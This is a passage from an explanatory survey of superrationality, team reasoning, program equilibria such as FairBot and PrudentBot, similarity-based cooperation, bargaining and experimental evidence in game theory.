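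The Harsanyi-Aumann doctrine offers a more general basis for expecting a partner to reach the same solution. John Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs can differ only because their information differs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Under these conditions, a buyer and a seller couldn't disagree about how likely a share is to rise. If every game also has a single rational solution, rational players with the same information will all find it.

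Senci reports two objections by Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis. The first is that no set of rules can contain the rules for its own application, so rational people may have to interpret the rules in new situations and may do so differently. Senci doesn't think this is decisive, since game theorists have studied rules that refer to themselves and have not always found them to fail. The second objection is that people need some way to learn each other's opinions before they can revise their own. Two players who meet once and choose without talking have no time to do this.

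Even if the doctrine is right, it leads best-response reasoners only to a Nash equilibrium, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect, and in Hi-Lo they could both choose Hi or both choose Lo. Hofstadter still needs his further step of comparing the outcomes in which both players make the same choice.

Shared code is the best evidence of a high copy probability, and it is much easier to establish for software than for people. Two programs may be installations of one file, although a copy given different information may still choose differently. Shared membership is evidence about ω, but people can belong to the same club or country without identifying with it. Bacharach thought that someone who does identify with a group sees herself as interchangeable with its other members. Senci notes that one player can see herself this way when the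 other does not, so Bacharach's theory doesn't seem to need the players to be alike. Sugden's requirement of assurance makes similarity matter again, because Ann must expect Bob to play the same strategy.

### Programs that cooperate on proof

Players would not have to guess how alike they were if they could inspect each other's reasoning. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined people who are "translucent", so others can partly tell whether they are disposed to cooperate. Computer programs can be inspected completely. Binmore considered players who exchange full descriptions of their programs before a game. He still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he thought that a rational player should be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from her and exploit their mistakes.

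In the 1980s, McAfee and Howard each described a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Ann and Bob both submit it, each gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair of programs is what Moshe Tennenholtz later called a program equilibrium. Even two causal decision theorists could reach it, because Ann's choice of program affects what Bob's program does.

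This form of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems with programs that search for proofs. One of them, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, in the standard formal system for arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. If the formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

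When two FairBots meet, it isn't obvious what they will do. Each is looking for a proof about the other, so it seems that they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the matter. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
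2. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 by examining FairBot's code. So it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument also works when the two programs are different. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A is provable, B is true, and if B is provable, A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof of it. FairBots written in different programming languages will therefore cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they still do so when they search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

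The result depends on FairBot needing a proof before it cooperates. A program that instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against a copy of itself, even though it is more trusting than FairBot. If there were a proof that the program defects against itself, it would find the proof and defect. By the same use of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both copies defect.

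*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also checks that neither program's author would want to replace their FairBot. A replacement could get 5 only by defecting while the other FairBot cooperated, but FairBot doesn't cooperate with programs that defect against it. So no replacement can get more than 3.

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it.

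The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system. FairBot defects against the constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradictions, which ordinary arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot's second test therefore includes this assumption.

These programs need neither a high copy probability nor a sense of membership. FairBot will cooperate with a program that reasons nothing like it, so long as it can prove that the program cooperates. But both programs must be open to inspection, and their behaviour must be simple enough to prove something about. The argument still works with a fixed limit on proof length if the limit is large enough, although Barasz and colleagues say such programs are often very far from efficient. Reading code doesn't solve Hi-Lo by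 itself. If Bob has submitted a program that always chooses Lo, Ann can do no better than submit one that chooses Lo too.

### Players who see one number

Few real players can read each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) ask whether much less information would be enough for cooperation. In their model, two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before choosing, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

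In the main example, each player's policy is a threshold. The policy cooperates if the measured difference is at most the threshold, and otherwise defects. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If Ann's threshold is 1/2 and Bob's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so Ann's policy cooperates if her error is at most 1/4, and Bob's cooperates if his error is at most 1/2.

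The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount d. The gap is now d, so Bob's policy defects with probability d. Hers defects with probability 2d, because the gap is larger and her threshold is lower. Defecting gains her 1 whatever Bob does, and she loses 3 whenever Bob's policy switches to defecting. On average she gains 2d and loses 3d, so she is better off keeping her threshold at 1, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

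The people who submit the policies are in an ordinary strategic situation. Ann's threshold affects the number Bob's policy receives, and so it causally affects what Bob's policy does. She doesn't have to treat her choice as evidence or suppose that a function has a different output. Oesterheld and colleagues say this is how they avoid the philosophical dispute about what a player should do against a copy.

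The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, Ann gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so lowering her threshold by d gains her about 4d and loses her about 3d. Mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium in this example. The highest threshold both players can share in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each policy cooperates two times in three and each player gets about 2.56 on average.

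There are also many equilibria. In the original example, the players are in equilibrium if they share any threshold above 0 and up to 1, or if both thresholds are at or below 0, where both policies always defect. Both players do better with a higher shared threshold, but if Bob submits 1/2, Ann's best response is also 1/2. Choosing thresholds is therefore a larger version of Hi-Lo, and best-response reasoning again doesn't determine which one to choose.

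Other measures of difference can support different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a suitable measure, policies can reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit them to. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one player might always cooperate while the other does so only two times in three. They also prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure is symmetric, never shows two different policies as closer than exact copies, and gives little information about policies that are far apart. This second theorem applies only to symmetric games in which each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 qualify, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't.

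Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate with similar partners in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −5. Two networks that started at random and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. This isn't surprising, because a policy that cooperates only with similar policies is a good response to another such policy, but not to most others. In another 28 runs, the experimenters first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks reached a partly cooperative result, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks could reach the equilibrium, but they lost some of their cooperation as they kept training against each other.

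Kundu and colleagues consider a player who is told how similar her partner is and has to choose a strategy. They start from a strategy that everybody in a symmetric game is expected to use. If Ann considers switching to another strategy, she assumes that Bob will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise use the expected strategy. The expected strategy is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if no switch looks profitable on this assumption. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, it is the best strategy for the players to share, as in Hofstadter's argument.

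This fills in the chance c that the copy rule left open. If everyone is expected to cooperate, a partner who doesn't switch cooperates, so c is 1. If everyone is expected to defect, c is 0. With the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues use, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold for b is 1/2 from either starting point. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann has no reason to switch from cooperating to defecting if b is at least 1/2, or from defecting to cooperating if b is at most 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable. If the players can also randomise, mutual defection is an equilibrium only if b is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation only if b is at least 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, they cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b).

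Kundu and colleagues prove that players who are nearly copies do nearly as well as copies. In any b-similarity equilibrium of a game with n players, each player's payoff falls short of the best shared payoff by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. When b is 0.95, the limit is 5 per cent of that difference for two players and about 62 per cent for twenty, so the guarantee is weak for a group as large as Hofstadter's. Some games have no such equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1.

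Kundu and colleagues present this as a description of how their models reason. They leave open whether an ideally rational player should reason this way. Causal decision theorists would say it should not.

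## Games with labels, roles or unequal payoffs

In Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob have the same options and symmetric payoffs, so it is obvious what choosing alike means. In other games, the players may have different names for their options, have different roles, or disagree about which outcome is best. Hofstadter's argument then needs an account of what counts as giving the same answer.

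### Matching and differing

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post, compares two games in which each player picks heads or tails. In the first, the players win if their picks match.

| | Bob picks heads | Bob picks tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann picks heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann picks tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Bob is an exact copy of Ann. She knows he will pick whatever she picks, so she picks heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and each gets 1. In the second game, the players win if they make different choices.

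| | Bob picks heads | Bob picks tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann picks heads | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann picks tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann is certain to pick heads or certain to pick tails, both players now get nothing. If each picks heads with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. So the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, and this works only if the tosses are independent.

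The second table is the first with Bob's two options renamed. Suppose two players must show the same face of a coin, but Bob's coin has the words on the wrong sides. They would then have to say different words. The change makes no difference to a best-response reasoner, since both games have two equilibria with a payoff of 1 and a mixed one with a payoff of 1/2. But a superrational player is sure to win the first game and wins the second at most half the time. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that superrationality can't guarantee a unique solution, or an equilibrium that is best for everyone, even in symmetric games.

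A commenter who knew about distributed computing, in which many processors run one program, was not surprised, because such processors can easily agree on something but have trouble acting differently from one another. Another commenter suggested that the description of the game include the knowledge of which decision is called "heads", so that renaming the options would change that knowledge too.

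This suggestion removes most of the paradox. Ann knows that Bob is a copy and that he will say the same word as she does. If someone swaps the names of his options, she has to replace the second fact with "Bob will say the opposite word", and then she wins both games. So superrationality doesn't have to treat the same game in two ways, but it needs a fact that isn't in the payoff table.

With exact copies, the physical situation determines whether the same choice leads both to the same object. Suppose two copies sit facing each other with two identical cups between them. If each reaches for the cup on its own left, they reach for different cups, so they win if they have to differ and lose if they have to match.

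Players who share only their rationality have to use the payoffs to work out which of their options correspond. They can do this in Hi-Lo because, whatever the options are called, each player has one that could pay 2 and another that could pay at most 1. They can also do it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each has one dominant option. But heads and tails have the same possible payoffs, so pairing heads with heads is no more reasonable than pairing heads with tails. The problem therefore affects only games with interchangeable options, not Hofstadter's main examples.

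### Random bits

Copies who can send each other messages can solve the second game almost every time. The first commenter described a method in which each copy tosses a coin n times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number picks one side and the other copy picks the opposite side. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses once more and uses the result to choose a side.

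The numbers are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the copies succeed at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the time, which is the figure the commenter gave. The extra toss turns half of the ties into successes, so the exact success rate is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 75 per cent with one bit each, about 94 per cent with three, and more than 99.9 per cent with ten.

The post's author objected that an exact copy learns nothing from a message, because it can predict the message from what it would send itself. This is right if the two copies' coins always land the same way. The method needs coins that land independently and a way to send messages.

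Players with different numerical labels can guarantee a winner if they can communicate. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) gives a program for the Platonia Dilemma in which each of the n players picks a random whole number from 0 to n − 1 and tells the others. Everyone divides the sum of these numbers by n, and only the player whose label corresponds to the remainder enters. Hofstadter's dice couldn't guarantee a winner, but his trillionaire forbade the players to contact each other.

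### Choosing a profile directly

A team reasoner doesn't need to know which of Ann's options corresponds to which of Bob's, because a profile specifies Ann's choice and Bob's choice separately. If we swap the names of Bob's options in Hi-Lo, the best profile becomes "Ann chooses Hi, Bob chooses Lo", and it is still worth 2 to each.

The two heads-or-tails games, matching and differing, each have two equally good profiles, so the team reasoner's schema gives no conclusion in either. She does no better at matching than at differing, while a player paired with her copy is sure to win at matching. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* leaves such games out, partly because team reasoning theorists have written little about them.

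Ties between equally good answers can greatly reduce the players' payoff. Istrate considers k players who each choose at random among r answers, all equally good if everyone gives the same one. The players may get as little as 1/rᵏ⁻¹ of the best payoff. With two answers, this fraction is 1/2 for two players and less than 1/500,000 for twenty.

In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) lets team reasoners coordinate by following existing practices. This works only if they share a custom, such as driving on the left.

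### Two concerts

In Istrate's example, Ann and Bob want to be together but disagree about where to go. Ann loves both Bach and Stravinsky but prefers Bach, while Bob prefers Stravinsky.

| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann goes to Bach | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

Hofstadter's argument is for symmetric games, and this game isn't symmetric. If both players still compare the two outcomes in which they go to the same concert, Ann chooses Bach and Bob chooses Stravinsky, so each goes alone.

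Rescaling makes the game symmetric but doesn't help. In standard game theory, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number changes none of her preferences, even between gambles. Dividing Ann's payoffs by three gives her 2 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, while the other player gets 1 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. Each player can now choose between "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", but if both make the same choice, they never meet. The best they can do without talking is to each toss a coin, which gives each an average of 3/4, less than the 1 either would get by joining the other at the other's favourite.

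Ghislain Fourny has extended superrationality to asymmetric games by repeatedly eliminating profiles that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. At most one profile survives. But Istrate notes that the method requires more than common knowledge of rationality and covers only games in which no player is indifferent between two profiles. It therefore doesn't cover this game, where both players are indifferent between the two ways of failing to coordinate.

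A functional decision theorist evaluates outcomes by her own payoffs, so Ann's input differs from Bob's even if they reason identically. An updateless player who was equally likely to turn out to be Ann or Bob would choose Bach, because its average payoff is 3.5, compared with 2.5 for Stravinsky. But if Bob has always known that he is Bob, he has no reason to care about that average, so he and Ann face a bargaining problem.

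### What bargainers can assume about each other

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. He is concerned about conflict between advanced AI systems, but most of his argument applies to any bargainers. In a collective action problem such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. Programs that cooperate only if the other program does can provide one. In a bargaining problem, the players prefer different outcomes, and moving from any of these to one that is better for one player makes the other worse off.

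His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both dare, while a lone darer gets 4 and the other driver gets 1. Ann should dare if she thinks the chance that Bob will dare is below one half. Two exact copies would both swerve. But if Bob may not be a copy, and would certainly swerve if he weren't, a functional decision theorist swerves only if the probability that Bob is a copy is at least 1/4.

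Some people expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid conflict by demanding only a fair share and rejecting unfair offers. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if nearly everybody does the same, or if the others adapt to whoever does it. He gives several reasons to doubt that they will all do the same:

- Two agents may accept the same decision theory but not follow the same decision procedure. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when an ideal calculation is too long.
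- The best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with. Two agents who became good at it among different opponents may have learned different methods.
- An agent who expects the other to give in has a reason to make her decision independent of the other's, and then demand more.

Ann refuses to adapt to Bob so that he can't exploit her. He may reason in the same way, so she can't count on him to adapt to her either.

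Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. Each player would like to ignore what she learns about the other's demand, because acting on it might lead her to give in. If both ignore it, they are playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices, and each relies on prior beliefs that the other may not share. If each initially believes the other has a 40 per cent chance of daring, both dare and get 0.

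Yudkowsky has proposed that each side accept not only the outcome it considers fair but also a series of outcomes that are increasingly bad for both and increasingly unfair to itself. In his example, a side that considers 100 each fair would also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Two players with slightly different ideas of fairness would then meet at a point that is a little wasteful but much better than fighting. DiGiovanni agrees that this works if both take part. But a player who expects the other to back down may refuse, because she thinks that making conflict less damaging would encourage the other to demand more.

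One commenter replied that players have other reasons to be moderate. A player may be able to read the other's code and see that it will refuse a greedy demand, or may know that most agents accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a greedy demand can also benefit when others can read its code. He argues convincingly that similar reasoners aren't guaranteed to agree. He doesn't argue that they will usually fight, and he expects greedy demands to be unusual because they are riskier than fair ones.

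He adds that even a Prisoner's Dilemma can involve bargaining if the players can randomise together. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann could propose that both cooperate two times in three and that she defect alone the rest of the time. She would average about 3.67 and Bob 2, which is still more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection.

### What the team should want

Two team reasoners who share an objective don't need to bargain over what to do, but someone has to choose the objective. Bacharach required only that the team prefer one profile to another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This doesn't settle which concert to attend. A team that wants the largest total goes to Bach, for 7 instead of 5, and a team that cares about its worse-off member goes to Stravinsky, where that member gets 2 instead of 1. If the team divides Ann's payoffs by three, both comparisons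 end in a tie. Both answers therefore depend on how a point for Ann compares with a point for Bob.

Colman, Pulford and Rose describe team reasoners as maximising the group's utility. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, object that adding up members' payoffs requires those payoffs to be comparable and can favour an outcome that sacrifices one member for another. They change a Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a lone defector gets 5 if it is Ann but 3 if it is Bob. The largest total is 5, when Bob cooperates and Ann defects. Tripling Bob's payoffs doesn't change his preferences, but the largest total is then 9, when Ann cooperates and Bob defects.

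Sugden avoids adding up players' payoffs by having team members pursue common interests without a common utility function. He treats each player's payoffs as her own judgement of her interests and attaches no formal meaning to comparisons between players. He counts an outcome as mutually beneficial if everyone gets at least what they could guarantee themselves and everyone's participation is necessary to bring it about.

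His Trust Game shows what this changes when the players have different roles. The first player can hold, which gives both 0, or send. If the first player sends, the second can keep, which gives the first player −1 and the second 5, or return, which gives both 2. Superrational reasoning gives no answer here because the players have different options. A team that wants the largest total is indifferent between keeping and returning, because the total is 4 either way. On Sugden's account, only sending and returning is mutually beneficial, because the first player could have guaranteed herself 0 by holding.

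However, both concerts satisfy his condition, and as Karpus and Radzvilas point out, it doesn't rank the outcomes that satisfy it. They propose that the team aim for the greatest mutual advantage, measured without comparing payoffs between players. *Strategic interdependence, hypothetical bargaining, and mutual advantage in non-cooperative games* examines how far bargaining theory can supply such a measure.

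One simple measure scores each outcome for each player from 0, for the most she can guarantee herself without randomizing, to 1, for the most she could get, and ranks outcomes by the lower of the two scores. If both go to Bach, Ann scores 1 and Bob scores 1/2. If both go to Stravinsky, the scores are reversed, so the two concerts tie. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin, each can expect 3/4, so the team does best by tossing one, provided Ann and Bob can both see the same coin.

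### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer's theory of Kantian optimisation gives the same answer as Hofstadter's argument, but for a different reason. A Kantian player asks which action she would want everybody to take, and takes it because she thinks it is right. She doesn't need Hofstadter's premise that reason has only one answer. Istrate defines a Kantian equilibrium as a profile that gives each player at least as much as she would get if everybody made the same change to their action.

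In Roemer's original version, players choose amounts, and the change can add the same number to every amount or multiply every amount by the same number. If Ann fishes for ten hours and Bob for four, she can ask whether she would like everyone to fish an hour more, or ten per cent more. People who do different amounts can still make "the same" change, but the theorist has to decide which kind of change counts.

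Istrate compares this with team reasoning. In his definition, a team has a utility function U that assigns a number to every profile, and one profile must get a higher number than another if it is better for some player and worse for none. A team reasoning equilibrium is a profile that maximises U. Since U has no other restrictions, any Pareto-optimal profile (one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off) is a team reasoning equilibrium for some choice of U.

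In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if U is Ann's payoff plus three times Bob's, mutual cooperation scores 12 but Ann cooperating alone scores 15, so the team has Ann cooperate while Bob defects. Istrate objects that nobody would want to describe this as Kantian. But the result comes from leaving U unspecified, and Sugden would reject this U. His later theory also permits a convention of choosing Lo in Hi-Lo, which isn't Pareto-optimal, so Istrate's definition doesn't cover every version of team reasoning.

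Istrate extends the Kantian idea by having all the players run the same program. A Kantian program equilibrium is a probability distribution over Pareto-optimal profiles. A shared program must be able to produce it, and no other distribution that meets these conditions can make one player better off without making another worse off. Istrate claims that if the program can draw a whole profile at random and tell each player their part, it can produce any mixture of Pareto-optimal profiles as an equilibrium, and Kantian and team reasoning equilibria coincide.

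The claim is not quite right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could toss a coin to decide which player cooperates alone. Both possible outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but each player gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated. The coin toss therefore fails Istrate's last condition. A program that always plays a single Pareto-optimal profile can fail it too. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while the coin toss gives each an average of 5.

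The claim does hold if the team's objective is a weighted sum of its members' payoffs, with every weight above zero. A mixture maximises some such sum exactly when no other mixture gives one player more without giving another less.

Istrate himself prefers programs that must treat the players alike, so that only chance decides who gets which role. He groups profiles that differ only in who does what and averages the payoffs in each group. The Kantian equilibria are then fair lotteries within the groups with the highest average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation has the higher average, so both players cooperate. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, lone defection has the higher average, so they toss a coin to decide who defects. A team that wants the largest total could instead have Bob defect, which is why Istrate counts Kantian equilibria as a proper subset of team reasoning equilibria.

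In these games, the average is half the total, so the Kantian players have the same goal as a team that maximises the total, but they also insist on a fair lottery over roles. Istrate defines this version only for games where the players have the same options and the best outcomes treat them symmetrically. He doubts that a practical general version exists, because it would have to define "the same course of action" for players with different options, such as those in the Trust Game.

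## What experiments and population models show

Superrational players, functional decision theorists and team reasoners often make the same choice, so people's choices rarely show how they reasoned. Someone who chooses Hi in a Hi-Lo game may expect her partner to think as she does, or she may see the two of them as a pair and do her part. An experiment can distinguish these reasons only if they lead to different choices. Most experimenters have instead compared team reasoning with some form of best-response reasoning.

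### Choosing a card

Hi-Lo can't separate the three views, because they all predict that players choose Hi. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, say that there is little experimental evidence on the game, but that virtually all players do choose Hi. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which supposes that people reason to different depths, also predicts this. In its simplest version, players at the lowest level choose at random, and each player above them plays the best response to others who she assumes reason one step less than she does. Hi is the best response to a random choice and to Hi itself, so everybody above the lowest level chooses Hi. People may reason this way even if Gold and Sugden are right that a rational player shouldn't.

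Researchers therefore use harder games, which go back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In one example, Ann and Bob each choose from four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9. Each card has a different pattern on its back, which the players can't see, and each player sees the cards in a separately shuffled order. They win the number on the card, in points, only if they pick cards with the same pattern.

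If both players pick a 10, they match a third of the time and each can expect 3.33, whereas if both pick the 9, they always match and get 9 each. A team reasoner therefore picks the 9. A player who thinks her partner is choosing at random expects to match one time in four whichever option she picks. Her expected payoff is 2.5 from a 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so she picks a 10. A player who expects her partner to reason this way also picks a 10.

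But a superrational player also picks the 9, because no other rule both players could follow is worth as much. So does anyone who expects her partner to choose the way she does. These choices can therefore show that people aren't best-responding to a partner who picks at random, but not whether they see their partner as similar to them or as a teammate.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in one-round coordination games. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Drawing also on questionnaires, the paper concludes that how players reason depends on the context of the decision. This is consistent with Bacharach's idea that different situations bring different frames to mind, but it doesn't predict which situations will do this.

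### Choosing what is best for the pair

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (2008), Colman, Pulford and Rose compared team reasoning with the prediction that people play a Nash equilibrium. One experiment used lifelike stories, and the other used abstract games with three options for each player, a single Nash equilibrium, and another outcome that both players preferred. In both experiments, most players chose the option predicted by team reasoning.

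This is good evidence against the equilibrium prediction, but other motives could explain it. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* points out that the games in the first experiment were "decomposable", which means that each choice adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so a player who cares about the total payoff will cooperate without thinking about a team. For the second experiment, it favors the explanation that only some of the players were team reasoners.

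Evidential reasoning is another possible explanation. People who expect others to choose as they do will prefer the best of the matched outcomes, with no need for a group agent. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, accept that this might explain their results, but reply that evidential reasoning gives the wrong answer in simple games where the best outcome requires the players to choose differently from each other.

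Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right. They get 2 each if Ann goes left and Bob goes right, 1 each if both go left, and nothing otherwise. If each is sure the other will make the same choice, they compare 1 for left with 0 for right, so both go left and get 1. But Bob should clearly go right, which would get them 2 each. This is a serious problem for people who project their own choice onto others whatever the game, but less so for evidential reasoners, who can notice that Ann's and Bob's positions differ and stop expecting the same choice.

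Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, used games that were mostly asymmetric and had no outcome that was best for both players, so that rival theories would predict different choices. The most successful theory, especially when each player had four options, was that people choose the best response to a partner who picks at random. Team reasoning also explained some choices, whether players had three options or four, as did a theory in which each player chooses as though the other will foresee her choice and respond to it. No single theory explained everyone's choices.

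David Butler tested Bacharach's version more directly in 2012. He used 25 assorted games in one experiment, and 20 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken in another. For each game he used Bacharach's theory to calculate ω, the chance that a player identifies with the group, assuming that the team aims for the largest total payoff. These values did not predict how many people chose the team's option, although the choices were consistent with team reasoning in a looser sense. Either ω doesn't work the way Bacharach thought or the teams had a goal other than the largest total.

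### Learning what the other player did

Hofstadter's trial with his twenty friends had only one condition, so it couldn't show whether anyone cooperated because they didn't yet know what the others had chosen. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in 1992 that comes close to testing this. Eighty Princeton students played a series of one-round games on computers, several of them Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, each player got 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25. Each student played the same dilemma three times, scattered among the other games. They played it once without knowing the other player's choice, once knowing that the other player had cooperated, and once knowing that the other player had defected.

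| What the student knew about the other player's choice | Share who cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| The other player had defected | 3% |

If students who didn't know the other player's choice had simply weighed up the two possible cases, they should have cooperated between 3 and 16 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of the sets of three games, the same student defected against both a known cooperator and a known defector, but cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice.

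Superrationality predicts this pattern, because the argument from symmetry no longer applies once a player has seen the other's choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choices if she thinks a match is likely enough. If q is the probability of a match, cooperating is worth 75q + 25(1 − q) to her and defecting is worth 30q + 85(1 − q), so q must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Functional decision theory also fits if she thinks that she and Bob run the same procedure and that he wasn't predicting how she would respond.

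Team reasoning has more trouble explaining these results. Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates in all three conditions if her team wants the largest total payoff. Sugden's team reasoner wants assurance, and knowing that her partner has already cooperated gives her about as much as she could have, so she should cooperate most in that condition. But fewer than half as many students cooperated when they knew their partner had cooperated as when they did not know their partner's choice.

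Bacharach could still explain the result by saying that the information changed the frame. A student who doesn't know the other's choice sees all four outcomes, including the one that is best for both, while a student who knows that the other has cooperated compares her own payoffs of 75 and 85, which may lead her to stop thinking in terms of "we". This explanation is plausible, but nobody would have derived it from the theory before seeing the results.

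Shafir and Tversky suggested that people often fail to think through what they would do in each possible case, and that some act as if their choice could influence the other player's without really believing that it can, which they called quasi-magical thinking. They did not credit the students with a theory of rational choice. They also gave some of the students a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program made the prediction, and about two in three took only one box. A program gains nothing when the player takes only one box, so Hurley's idea that people see the predictor as a partner doesn't explain this result very well, unless people treat programs like people.

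Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger defended an evidential explanation of cooperation in 2005. On this account, a player who leans towards cooperating treats her inclination as a sign of what people like her will do, and so expects the other player to cooperate. That expectation alone doesn't explain why she cooperates, since a best-response reasoner who shared it would defect for the larger payoff. She must also think that the other player is more likely to have defected if she defects. An experiment showing that cooperators expect cooperation therefore doesn't establish the evidential explanation. Their decision to cooperate may have led them to expect it, or they may have expected it first and cooperated to return the favour.

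In 2009 the psychologist Ilan Fischer made the idea quantitative. In his theory, a player cooperates when her perceived similarity to her partner is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs. The threshold is the match probability at which an evidential reasoner would switch to cooperating, so it is 5/7 in Ann and Bob's game and 4/7 in Shafir and Tversky's. His experiments supported the prediction that people cooperate more as perceived similarity rises.

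This is the clearest evidence that likeness matters, but it doesn't favour superrationality over functional decision theory. Fischer's players reacted to a probability of choosing alike, and his theory doesn't distinguish between people who run the same procedure and people who merely tend to do the same thing. Team reasoning could also explain part of the effect. Similarity may make a stranger feel like one of "us", and the player would then cooperate as a member of the pair, regardless of how likely she thought a match was. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to vary similarity while holding fixed how close the players feel.

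### Friends and strangers

Thom and colleagues showed players cards like Schelling's, then asked them to rate how similar they thought their partner was to them. Players also chose one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped by different amounts, to show how close they felt to their partner. The researchers used this closeness as their measure of group identification.

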